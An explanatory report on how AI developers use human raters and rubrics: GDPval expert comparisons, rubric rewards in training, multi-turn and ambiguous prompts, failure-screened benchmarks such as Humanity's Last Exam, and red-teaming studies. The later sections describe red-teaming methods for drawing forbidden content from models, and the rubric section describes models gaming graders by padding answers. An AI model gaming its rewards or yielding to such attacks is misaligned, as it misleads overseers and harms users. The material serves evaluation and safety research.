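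OpenAI used 220 of these tasks for its published results. Experts in the same occupation ranked the model's product against the professional's without being told which was which. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading one model this way takes roughly 2,000 hours of expert time.

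Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an AI judge to make the same choices. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The team released it as a cheaper alternative to the experts but does not consider it a full substitute for them. Removing the labels didn't fully hide which model had done the work, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models often used em dashes.

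Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, with graders rating its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on layout and appearance, and GPT-5 on accuracy. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work and formatting carefully raised its win rate by 5 percentage points, so some of the score reflects presentation. Rewarding presentation is less of a problem here than in a chat, because a client who pays for a slide deck wants it to look right.

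Other experts then rated the severity of GPT-5's losses, which a win rate doesn't measure. Most often they called its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covers wrong diagnoses and insults to customers.

By April 2026 the leading models were well past parity with professionals. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported wins or ties against the professional's work in 84.9% of comparisons for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. As models approach 100%, this baseline becomes less useful for telling them apart. Patwardhan and colleagues had anticipated this and suggested using the work of stronger models as the baseline instead.

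Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, instead compares models with one another and gives each an Elo rating, the system used for ranking chess players. Claude Opus 5.5 leads its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which includes models released in November 2026, with 1,866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so these three are effectively tied. The ratings don't measure how often any of them would beat a professional. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) used an earlier version of this ranking in July, and the company's tables for GPT-6 Astra include no GDPval result.

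GDPval tasks are also easier than the jobs they come from in one important way, because the request states almost everything the model needs to know. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse. Benchmark coverage of occupations is also limited. Of the 923 occupations in Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, only 208 have even one task with at least five prompts in the benchmarks it indexes.

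In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) think it is a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP. They expect AI revenue to be concentrated in fields such as chip design and finance, and the best model scores only 12% on the benchmark they built for those fields. Which choice is better depends on the purpose. GDPval is a better measure of ordinary office work, and GDPx deliberately leaves out sectors such as government and insurance.

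Some weak evidence links GDPval to actual use. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) found that larger gains on the benchmark went with faster growth in businesses' use of OpenAI's most capable models. The correlation was 0.34 across 19 types of department, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With 19 data points, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

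### Rubrics as training rewards

Developers can use rubrics to train models as well as to test them. In mathematics and coding, they can reward a model automatically when its answer matches a reference answer or its code passes tests. Gunjal and colleagues, at Scale AI, wanted a similar reward for questions whose answers a program can't check.

In this method, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 responses to a prompt. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, replaces the reward model used in RLHF and scores the responses using a rubric written for that prompt. Partial credit helps because if all 16 responses fail a pass-or-fail test, they get the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. With a rubric, one might score 0.30 and another 0.50.

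Gunjal and colleagues trained the model in several ways to find out what the rubrics contributed, then tested each version on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge gives a score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| AI judge gives a score from 1 to 10 after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
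| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric method beat the plain 1-to-10 score by 12 percentage points. But showing the judge a reference answer gained 7.8 points, so the rubric added only about 4. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperformed scoring with a reference answer, but the difference in this table is only 0.3 points. AI-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' when the model writing them could see a reference answer. For training, then, an expert's time may be as well spent writing one very good answer as writing a list of criteria.

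In the main experiments, rubrics produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond over the plain 1-to-10 score. GPT-4o-mini graded answers in both training and the HealthBench test, so some of the 31% may come from the trained model learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The GPQA gain is smaller but more convincing, because those questions have known answers.

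Later work combines rubrics with other rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, describes a 2026 experiment that rewarded a model for correct answers to closed problems and used rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination did better than either reward alone. The survey also covers rubrics for mathematics that penalise bad reasoning even when the final answer is right, which an answer key can't do. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) applies rubrics, along with feedback from subject experts, to training agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps).

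### How rubrics fail

A rubric can leave out what matters most in favor of criteria that are easier to check. In an example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark for tax work, a woman who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that she would meet the residence requirement for a large tax break on either date. It didn't mention that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027, which could be expensive if the sale fell through or took longer than planned. The answer would still get full marks under a rubric that covered only the question she asked.

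The usual remedy is to write criteria for each request and include what an experienced professional would raise unprompted. Gunjal and colleagues' results support writing criteria for each request, since a fixed list of general criteria for all prompts worked worse. Labelling each criterion's importance did not improve the score in one comparison, where the model scored 37.2% after training on full rubrics and 38.8% after training on rubrics without the labels. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the minor criteria seem to have helped. But these scores come from HealthBench, which grades responses with long lists of criteria and may favour models trained on long lists.

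The judge can also read the whole rubric and give one overall score instead of adding up points. This method worked best overall in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, and it lets the judge give some weight to qualities the rubric doesn't list. But nobody can see exactly how the judge weighed the criteria.

Models can also learn to satisfy the rubric instead of the user. If a rubric has no penalty for length, a model can gain points by mentioning everything an expert might have listed. For this reason, HealthBench Professional deducts 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This discourages pure padding, but a model can still gain by guessing. If an extra 500 characters might meet a criterion worth 10 points, adding them raises the expected score when the chance of meeting it is above about 15%.

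Poor rubrics make this worse. One chemistry prompt in Gunjal and colleagues' training data is about how "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers, affect solubility. The AI-written rubric repeats the misspelling and gives 4 points for explaining what immulcifiers do. It gives another 4 for discussing a solubility measure that, by the rubric's own description, is meant for ionic compounds, although the substance in question isn't ionic. A model trained on many rubrics like this would learn to discuss every term in a prompt, even terms that make no sense. Expert review should catch such mistakes, but it is expensive for a dataset of 20,000 prompts. Developers can also test the trained model with a different judge, on questions with known answers, or in blind comparisons by experts. These tests can show that rubric scores have risen without a matching improvement elsewhere, though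 they don't stop a model from gaming its rubrics.

Experts also disagree about what a good answer needs. When GDPval's second group of experts reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they judged its work better than the professional's in 23% of their ratings. HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that most of the reviewing physicians support, which makes its scores easier to trust but less informative. GPT-4o and GPT-5 thinking are 35 points apart on the full benchmark and only 7 points apart on Consensus. Most models already do what doctors agree on, at least for these critical behaviours, so the differences between models show up mainly on criteria that have had less checking. HealthBench Professional compromises by keeping detailed criteria but having several physicians settle on them over three phases of review. This still produces a single rubric, so a response that follows an outvoted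 physician's advice will lose points even if that physician was right.

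## Writing multi-turn and ambiguous prompts

Every comparison and rubric needs a prompt. Users send chatbots an enormous number of prompts for free, but developers pay raters to write more because users' prompts leave gaps. In Ouyang and colleagues' sample of prompts from OpenAI's customers, 45.6% asked the model to generate text, 3.5% asked it to classify something and 1.9% asked it to extract information. More than 96% of the data was in English. A developer that wants its model to sort complaints in Portuguese may wait a long time for customers to supply enough examples. Many user requests are also too easy to show where a good model fails.

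Using customers' prompts also raises questions of consent and privacy, whereas paid writers can invent the personal details in theirs. OpenAI repeatedly notified InstructGPT's customers that it could train on what they typed. It filtered personal information out of the training prompts and left out prompts that came through customers' finished products.

Users also rarely supply the right answer with their prompts. OpenAI's raters had to infer what each customer wanted and skip prompts that were very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater's interpretation could differ from what the customer meant. A rater who writes a prompt knows what it means and can attach an answer or a rubric to it.

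OpenAI had few direct instructions on which to train the first InstructGPT models. Customers seldom gave the original GPT-3 such instructions, probably because it followed them badly. OpenAI therefore asked its raters to write three kinds of prompt. A plain prompt was any task the rater could think of, as long as the tasks stayed varied. A few-shot prompt combined an instruction with several worked examples, such as a request to sort library enquiries by subject, followed by five enquiries already sorted. For user-based prompts, raters worked from what people said they wanted to build when they applied to join the waiting list for OpenAI's models.

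Customers then tried the early models and wrote the kind of prompts OpenAI had lacked. All of the roughly 31,000 training prompts in the reinforcement learning stage came from customers.

### Building a multi-turn prompt

To test whether a model still follows an instruction after the conversation has moved on, a rater plans a series of messages. The rater gives an instruction, changes the subject, revises something and then makes a request that the model can answer correctly only if it has kept track. This invented example is about a village talent show.

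| Turn | Purpose | The user's message | What the rater checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction | Plan a talent show that starts at 19:00, in this order: choir (15 minutes), magician (10), poet (10), band (20). Use the 24-hour clock throughout this conversation. | The acts start at 19:00, 19:15, 19:25 and 19:35. |
| 2 | Distraction | What should I do if the microphone starts to whistle? | The advice is sound, such as moving the microphone away from the loudspeakers, and the programme has not changed. |
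| 3 | Revision | Give the choir 5 more minutes and put the magician last. | The poet now starts at 19:20, the band at 19:30 and the magician at 19:50. |
| 4 | Test | Go back to the original order, but keep the longer choir slot. The poet needs 15 minutes to get ready, so when should she arrive? | The answer is 19:15. |

A wrong answer at turn 4 also helps the rater identify which mistake the model made. A model that left the magician at the end would answer 19:05, and one that restored the whole original programme, including the shorter choir slot, would answer 19:10. "7:15 pm" is the right time but breaks the instruction from turn 1.

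The rater can't simply paste in all four messages, because the model's replies become part of the conversation. If the model gets the times wrong at turn 3, the rater has to decide whether to correct it or to stop and record the failure. For a benchmark, developers can avoid this by keeping the earlier turns the same, including the model's replies, and scoring only the last response.

### MultiChallenge

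*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Scale AI, uses this approach. Its 273 conversations have up to ten turns and average five turns and about 1,200 words. They fall into four categories, and the table shows how human raters scored the two best models at launch.

| Category | Conversations | What the model has to do | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
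| Instruction retention | 69 | Keep following an instruction from the first turn | 58.6% | 34.3% |
| Inference memory | 113 | Use a relevant detail from earlier without a reminder | 37.3% | 41.5% |
| Reliable versioned editing | 41 | Find and revise the right version of a text or plan | 24.4% | 39.0% |
| Self-coherence | 50 | Stay consistent with its own replies when the user contradicts them | 45.5% | 34.1% |
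| Average of the four categories | | | 41.4% | 37.2% |

The other four models averaged between 12.5% (GPT-4o) and 20.0% (Gemini 1.5 Pro). All six models date from 2024, so these scores show how hard the test was at launch but are little guide to how current models would do. Longer conversations were not noticeably harder than shorter ones, perhaps because all were short compared with what the models could read at once.

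AI models wrote the first drafts of the conversations. One planned a conversation likely to cause a particular kind of mistake, another played the user, and a third, picked at random from the six leading models, replied. If the planner spotted a mistake, the system saved the conversation for a person to edit. It discarded conversations that reached the turn limit without a mistake being spotted.

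Human raters then checked that each conversation fitted its category, sounded natural and made at least three of the six models fail for a fair reason. Two more layers of reviewers checked the raters' work. Editing a drafted conversation took 73.6 minutes on average, compared with 154.4 minutes for writing one from scratch.

The raters also wrote a yes-or-no question for each conversation that a judge could answer from the last response alone. For the talent show, it might be "Does the response tell the poet to arrive at 19:15?" With these questions, AI judges agreed with human raters about 94% of the time. When the judges instead saw the whole conversation and general criteria for its category, they agreed about 37% of the time. The models failed roughly three quarters of the time, so a judge that failed every response would have agreed with the raters much more often. The AI judges were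 apparently passing many bad responses, perhaps because they lost track of the conversation in the same ways as the models they were judging.

### Kinds of ambiguity

The difficulty in an ambiguous prompt is deciding what the user wants. Some have two or more reasonable readings. "Which country has won the most World Cups?", for example, has different answers for men's football, women's football and cricket. Others lack a necessary fact, as when someone asks how much paint a bedroom needs without giving its size.

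Instructions can also conflict. If the talent show has to end by 20:00 and the user adds a five-minute encore to the final programme, it will run until 20:05. In MultiChallenge's instruction-retention conversations, the user never contradicts the first instruction. Finally, the purpose of a request may be unclear. A tenant who asks for a lease summary might be deciding whether to sign or looking for a way out, and different clauses matter in each case.

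A clarifying question isn't always the best response. A model can answer the World Cup question for all three competitions in a sentence, and it can explain how to calculate the amount of paint. For the encore, it should probably ask whether the user would rather finish late or shorten an act. A rater who writes an ambiguous prompt therefore needs to record what makes it ambiguous and which responses are acceptable.

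Ambiguity is common in real requests. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) uses a collection of Google searches, about 56% of which annotators had identified as ambiguous. The ambiguous searches in the test set averaged 3.7 answers each. InstructGPT's raters skipped the least clear prompts, which probably removed many of the cases where a clarifying question would have been most useful.

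### Why rating a single turn favors guessing

Models often choose one reading of an ambiguous prompt and answer it without asking what the user meant. Zhang and colleagues suspect this comes partly from how companies collect preferences, because raters usually judge only the next response and don't see where a clarifying question would lead.

Suppose a model answers the World Cup question for men's football, and 60% of the raters had men's football in mind. Suppose those raters give the answer a 5 and the other 40% give it a 1. All of them would give a clarifying question a 3, because it is sensible but doesn't yet give them any information.

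Guess: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4

Clarifying question: 3.0

The guess scores higher even though it is wrong for four people in ten. Now suppose the raters reply to the clarifying question and see the model's next response. They all get the answer they wanted, one turn late, and score the question 4.5, well above the guess.

More generally, if a share p of raters have the model's reading in mind, the guess scores 1 + 4p on average. It beats a question that scores 3 whenever p is above 50%, but one that scores 4.5 only when p is above 87.5%. So even when raters see the next turn, guessing is still better than asking if nearly all of them have the same reading in mind.

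Some ways of combining ratings would make the problem worse. If three of five raters interpret an ambiguous prompt as the model did, a majority vote records only their judgment. Nvidia's practice of keeping the three closest ratings would probably discard the ratings of the two who interpreted it differently.

Zhang and colleagues tested the alternative by training small models on judgments of the later turn. They replaced human raters with simulated users, each given an answer that a human annotator had supplied for a real search. The model proposed six clarifying questions, the simulated users replied, and the model answered. Training then favored the questions that led the most users to the answers they wanted.

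The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which rise when a system finds the answers that different users wanted and fall when it gives wrong ones.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Ask a question, learned from examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| The same, plus scores for the question alone | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| The same examples, plus judgments of the later answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

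Judging the later answer gained 4 to 6 points over judging the question alone, which supports the argument. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the scores for single questions came from an existing reward model trained on other data. The simulated users also knew which answer they wanted. Zhang and colleagues threw out replies that contained the answer, but the rest could still have given hints, which may partly explain why asking also helped on searches with only one answer.

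The best models in the table asked a question every time, which would annoy most people. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to choose between asking and answering. The Llama 2 version asked 56% of the time and scored 24.3, a much smaller improvement over answering directly than the models that always asked. Its choices matched the annotators' labels of which searches were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. The training seems to have taught the models what to ask much better than when to ask.

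### Prompts that count only if the model fails

For some tasks, a company accepts or pays for a prompt only if the model gets it wrong. The rater writes a question with a reference answer, and the system runs the question through one or more models. If they answer correctly, the rater has to make the question harder or start again. In similar tasks that test content rules, the rater tries to make a model produce forbidden text instead of a wrong answer.

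*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes a public version of this task, organised by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, competing for prizes instead of earning an hourly wage. They wrote questions with short, checkable answers and detailed explanations of the solutions. The system tested text-only questions on six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and an AI judge compared the models' answers with the reference answers. Every model had to get a short-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess.

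Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts and produced about 13,000 questions that were too hard for the models. Reviewers with graduate degrees then suggested improvements, and the organisers and trained reviewers chose the final set, of which 2,500 questions are public. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, so fewer than 1% of attempts won a prize. Everyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

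At launch, scores ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which was tested only on the questions without images. Phan and colleagues note that scores were low partly because of how the questions were selected. They thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025.

This kind of selection saves a lot of expert time. The models eliminated more than 80% of attempts before a reviewer had to read them, and the remaining questions showed much more clearly what the models couldn't do.

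But the resulting questions reflect the weaknesses of the models used for screening. Since at least three of the six models had to fail each MultiChallenge conversation, their average score could hardly have been above 50%, however good they were at ordinary conversations. Models not used for screening had an advantage. In automatic scoring, Llama 3.2 3B got 16.9%, about the same as Llama 3.1 405B, which was one of the six. The 405B model is more than a hundred times larger, and the 3B model is unlikely to be as good.

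Sirdeshmukh and colleagues acknowledge this bias but point out that Claude and o1-preview still did better than the open models they tested later. A developer that trains on such data may fix one model's faults and find that its next model has different ones.

### Faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam

A good model will also fail a question whose reference answer is wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that contributors submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong reference answers. The models solve 80% of the sound questions but never match a wrong answer. The screening passes 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. If the models solved 95% of the sound questions, just over half of the questions that passed would be faulty. Screening by failure therefore needs better human checking as models improve.

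Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam to verify a full solution if it would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, later audited 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using independent experts and an AI agent that searches the literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

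Phan and colleagues found less disagreement in their own review. Experts disputed about 18% of a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions, after several reviewers had looked at each question and its author had replied. The figure would have been 25% if one reviewer's objection had been enough to count a question as disputed. Phan and colleagues estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set.

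The lower figures may be fairer to obscure but correct answers. In several cases, one reviewer found a decades-old paper that settled the matter, and some questions come from contributors' own experiments, which a literature search may not cover. But contributors have a reason to defend their questions, and questions whose answers outsiders can't verify are poorly suited to a test.

*HLE-Verified* (2026) sorts the defects into errors in the question, the answer and the worked solution. Some questions lack the information needed to reach an answer or leave out a critical assumption. A rater might leave the same gaps in an ambiguous prompt on purpose, but when an exam question has one accepted answer, they make the score on that question meaningless.

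A question can also have a defensible answer and still be a poor test. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, a comment on the forum Hacker News, Metacelsus complains of "gotchas" such as a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The expected answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which laboratories have made only a few atoms. A model that answered radon, the rarest natural one, would lose the point for missing a trick, which tells a developer little about how well the model knows chemistry.

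Errors mattered less when the best model scored 13.4%, but if about 15% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that correctly answers every other question will score only about 85%. A higher score may mean that it has learned the mistakes. The organisers have paid outsiders to report errors, had students solve a sample of questions in full and removed questions that were easy to look up. They also maintain a corrected version, HLE-Rolling. The 2026 release replaced some easy questions with harder ones, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, and should give researchers an alternative when errors in the original start to limit scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original as a legacy test and uses HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version, in its main index.

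Google DeepMind has looked for failures on easy questions instead. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts, chosen partly for how surprising it would be if a leading model failed them. In one prompt, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. Almost anyone can check the answer, so a wrong reference answer is much less likely to remain in the set. A three-week public contest offers $50,000 in prizes for more tasks that leading models get wrong, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026).

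The prompts come in families of four closely related prompts, which helps show whether a failure was a fluke. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of individual prompts correctly, but on average they got all four prompts in a family right only 85.8% of the time. If a model has a 97% chance of answering each prompt correctly and its mistakes are independent, it will get all four right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89), so occasional random mistakes would produce much of the drop. A rater who tries enough easy prompts will eventually get a wrong answer from a very good model, so a developer should run the failed prompt several more times before treating the failure as a weakness.

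## Trying to make models produce forbidden content

Red teaming is like writing questions to stump a model, except that there is no reference answer for checking whether the model has broken its content rules. The rater usually makes the first judgment.

### One attempt from start to finish

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the task Anthropic gave to crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs online. The table goes through Anthropic's form using an invented example, an attempt to get an AI assistant to write fake reviews for a bakery.

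| Stage | What the rater does | The bakery attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Reads that the conversation may contain upsetting material and agrees to the terms | The rater agrees |
| Plan | Describes the attempt in a few words | "Get the assistant to write reviews by customers who don't exist" |
| Conversation | Exchanges about four messages with the assistant | The rater asks for help with advertising, then for the reviews |
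| Choice | Picks the more harmful of two responses after each message | One response refuses. The other writes a review but says that posting it would be dishonest. The rater picks the second. |
| Report | Rates the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful) | 2, because the assistant wrote a review but discouraged its use |

When raters try to make a model produce forbidden content, they pick the more harmful of two responses, rather than the better one as in an ordinary preference comparison. Anthropic showed two responses partly to give raters more chances of getting a harmful one. If a model breaks its rules in 10% of its responses, at least one response in a pair will do so about 19% of the time (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). A developer can also train on the raters' choices as it would on any other comparison.

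Raters had to write the plan first so they would keep to one topic. Each paid task consisted of five conversations, usually on five different topics.

Later projects keep most of this outline but often assign the rater a target, such as a particular rule to make the model break or a particular group of people to ask about.

### Anthropic's 2022 study

Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through Upwork. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Workers could finish at least two sets an hour and so earn at least $15, California's minimum wage at the time. Upwork freelancers got $20 an hour. The researchers collected 38,961 attempts and paid workers at least $60,000, or a little over $1.50 per attempt.

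Ganguli and colleagues told raters to "make the AI behave badly" and gave them a short list of possible topics. They also asked raters to be creative and avoid obvious profanity, but otherwise let them choose how to attack. They didn't define "harmful" because they considered the concept too complex and subjective. Each rater talked to one of twelve models, assigned at random, without knowing which.

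By their own ratings, raters succeeded about 35% of the time, though people who later reviewed a sample often disagreed about what counted as success. Anthropic needed training data from one model, which received 17,739 attempts, or 46% of the total. About 70% of all attempts were against weakly protected models, whose only protection, if any, came from a set of example conversations. The 35% success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often people could have broken a finished product.

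About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts. They averaged more than 600 each, while everyone else averaged fewer than 30. Some raters were also much better at the task than others. When Ganguli and colleagues adjusted their analysis for who had made each attempt, their main results held.

But no adjustment can add attacks that nobody tried. Some crowdworkers reused a template, filling in the blanks of a single request with one group of people after another. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned money for each set of conversations, so reusing a template, which took seconds, paid better than thinking of a new attack. As a result, Anthropic learned roughly the same thing from many of the attempts.

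Reviewers labelled 1,000 attempts by subject, and the five most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying and cheating. Attempts in the last category succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. In another 916 attempts in the full dataset, people tried to get personal information, and the models seem to have made up at least some of the addresses they gave.

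Anthropic also saw gaps in the data. The models had learned some programming, but nobody tried to get harmful code from them. Anthropic's own staff found that a model would break its rules when playing certain characters, but the published data included no attacks of this type. Some crowdworkers asked for instructions that only a chemist or a weapons specialist could have checked, and a rater without that knowledge might report nonsense as a great success.

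### Which models were hardest to break

The twelve models were of four types, each in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

| Type | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Reads one example conversation before it responds | The baseline |
| Prompted | Reads 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | About as easy to break as the plain model |
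| Rejection sampling | Writes 16 responses, scores them for harm with a second model, and shows the rater the two that score best | Hardest to break overall, though often because it was evasive |
| RLHF | Learns in training to write responses that the second model scores well | Harder to break at larger sizes, by the second model's scores |

Rejection sampling works well because a model has to fail very often before all its samples are harmful. Even if half its responses were harmful, a batch of 16 would contain at least two harmless ones more than 99.9% of the time. The rater would see a harmful response only if the second model ranked the batch wrongly, or if the conversation had reached a point where nearly every response was harmful. But the developer has to generate 16 responses each time, whereas RLHF takes a lot of computation during training but little afterwards.

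The study's best-known finding is that RLHF models became harder to provoke into harmful responses as they grew. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the trend appears in scores from the second model, a reward model for harmlessness, and the RLHF models had been trained specifically to raise those scores. The raters' own reports of success showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. The two measures tend to agree, so the trend may well be real, but part of it could come from larger models being better at scoring well on the reward model.

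Raters' reports did match the scores in two respects. Rejection sampling was hard to break, and example conversations alone gave no visible protection. The second result surprised Ganguli and colleagues, because the same examples had made their models less toxic in earlier tests with fixed prompts. The main reason to pay people to test models is that they can try again after a refusal, which makes the test harder.

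### One rule at a time

That same year, DeepMind gave raters much narrower instructions. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a research chatbot that could search Google before answering. DeepMind wrote a list of rules for it, including bans on threats, insults and pretending to be human. Each rater received one rule, tried to trick Sparrow into breaking it, and reported whether it did.

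According to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), raters could get Sparrow to break a rule 8% of the time after it was trained. The original model broke the rules roughly three times as often.

We can't tell from Sparrow's 8% and Anthropic's 35% which company had the safer model. Sparrow's raters had to get the model to break a named rule, while Anthropic's could count anything they considered harmful, and the kinds of conversation also differed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such success rates can be treated as measures of safety. DeepMind's comparison of Sparrow with its earlier model is more useful because it used the same rules and kind of task for both.

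Naming a rule gives the developer a clearer record. If a rater reports only that "the model said something harmful", someone still has to work out what was wrong, but a report that the model broke the rule on impersonating people identifies the fault. Naming rules also lets the developer decide how many times raters try to break each one.

A list of rules can also be incomplete. DeepMind called Sparrow's rules preliminary and said a more complete set would need input from experts, users and affected groups.

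### Instructions assembled by a computer

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, went further and had a program write a separate assignment for each conversation at Google DeepMind. An assignment could specify up to five things:

- the rule to break
- how hard to push, from low to high
- the kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment
- a topic, which the rater chose but had to settle on before starting
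- for the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the group of people to target

For example, a rater might have to test the rule on stereotypes by posing as someone looking for information about office work, applying little pressure and targeting white men. The program picked race, gender or a combination of the two at random, so raters didn't have to think of which groups to test. More than 200 raters produced 8,360 conversations in January 2024. The conversations averaged 16 turns and were much longer than Anthropic's.

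Weidinger and colleagues then compared the topics of four sets of conversations: their own, Anthropic's from 2022, a set from a public red-teaming event at the hacker convention DEF CON, and a set that users of a Google DeepMind system had flagged because the system behaved badly. A program sorted samples of about 3,000 to 4,000 conversations from each set into 20 clusters, which people then named. The table combines some of these clusters.

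| Subject | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and malicious acts | 36% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Race and gender bias | 6% | 3% | 42% | 4% |
| Passwords and personal data | 3% | 25% | 0.4% | 3% |
| Medicine and wellness | 4% | 4% | 14% | 4% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1% | 30% |

Anthropic's open-ended instructions and STAR's generated ones produced about equally varied attacks. The three largest clusters contain 52% of Anthropic's conversations and 56% of STAR's. STAR's raters concentrated on the subjects their employer had chosen, while Anthropic's drifted towards crime and explicit stories. The advantage of generated instructions therefore seems to be control over the subject rather than greater variety.

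None of the three red-teaming sets looks much like the conversations that users flagged. Images and software made up 13% of the flagged set, and STAR's raters couldn't upload files. The mismatch isn't necessarily a failure, because users also flag bad recommendations and unnecessary refusals that break no content rule. The clusters may also reflect differences in writing style. Still, a developer that relied only on red teaming would learn very little about most of the user complaints in this sample.

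With the narrow assignments, Weidinger and colleagues found no significant difference in how the model treated races or genders taken separately, but it was more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped text about some groups of non-white women. Finding this required enough attempts on every combination of race and gender, which 50 busy crowdworkers choosing their own subjects would be unlikely to make.

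### Matching raters to the groups discussed

STAR also tested whether it matters who does the work. Among Anthropic's 2022 raters, about four in five of the 115 who answered a survey described themselves as white. Weidinger and colleagues recruited raters of several races and genders. They gave half of the attacks targeting each group to members of that group and half to other people.

Members of the target group were no better than non-members at making the model break its rules, but they judged the finished conversations differently. They said that the model had broken the rule on hate speech or stereotypes in 45% of the conversations they judged.

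*STAR* gives two figures for everyone else, 30% in its text and 39% in a table. Both seem wrong, because the same table lists 41% for both hate speech and stereotypes, so the combined rate should also be about 41%. The gap is therefore probably around 4 percentage points, not 15. Only the difference for hate speech, 50% against 41%, was statistically significant.

In these disagreements, members of a group more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes. Other raters more often objected when the model failed to challenge something hateful the user had said, and they were more likely to let a conversation pass if the model had added a disclaimer. A company that uses a mixed pool and takes the majority view would lose some of this information. STAR kept every judgment and asked a third person to weigh the arguments when the first two raters' judgments were far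 apart.

Assigning attacks to matched raters therefore seems less useful than assigning judgments to them. Matching the attacks also left STAR with fewer conversations about non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, because it couldn't recruit enough raters from those groups.

### Harmful prompts with harmless twins

In April 2025 Business Insider reported on leaked documents from Air Galoshes, a red-teaming project on Scale AI's platform Outlier. The project asked raters for matched pairs of harmful and benign prompts. It gave them a fixed definition of harm and one absolute prohibition, and required variety.

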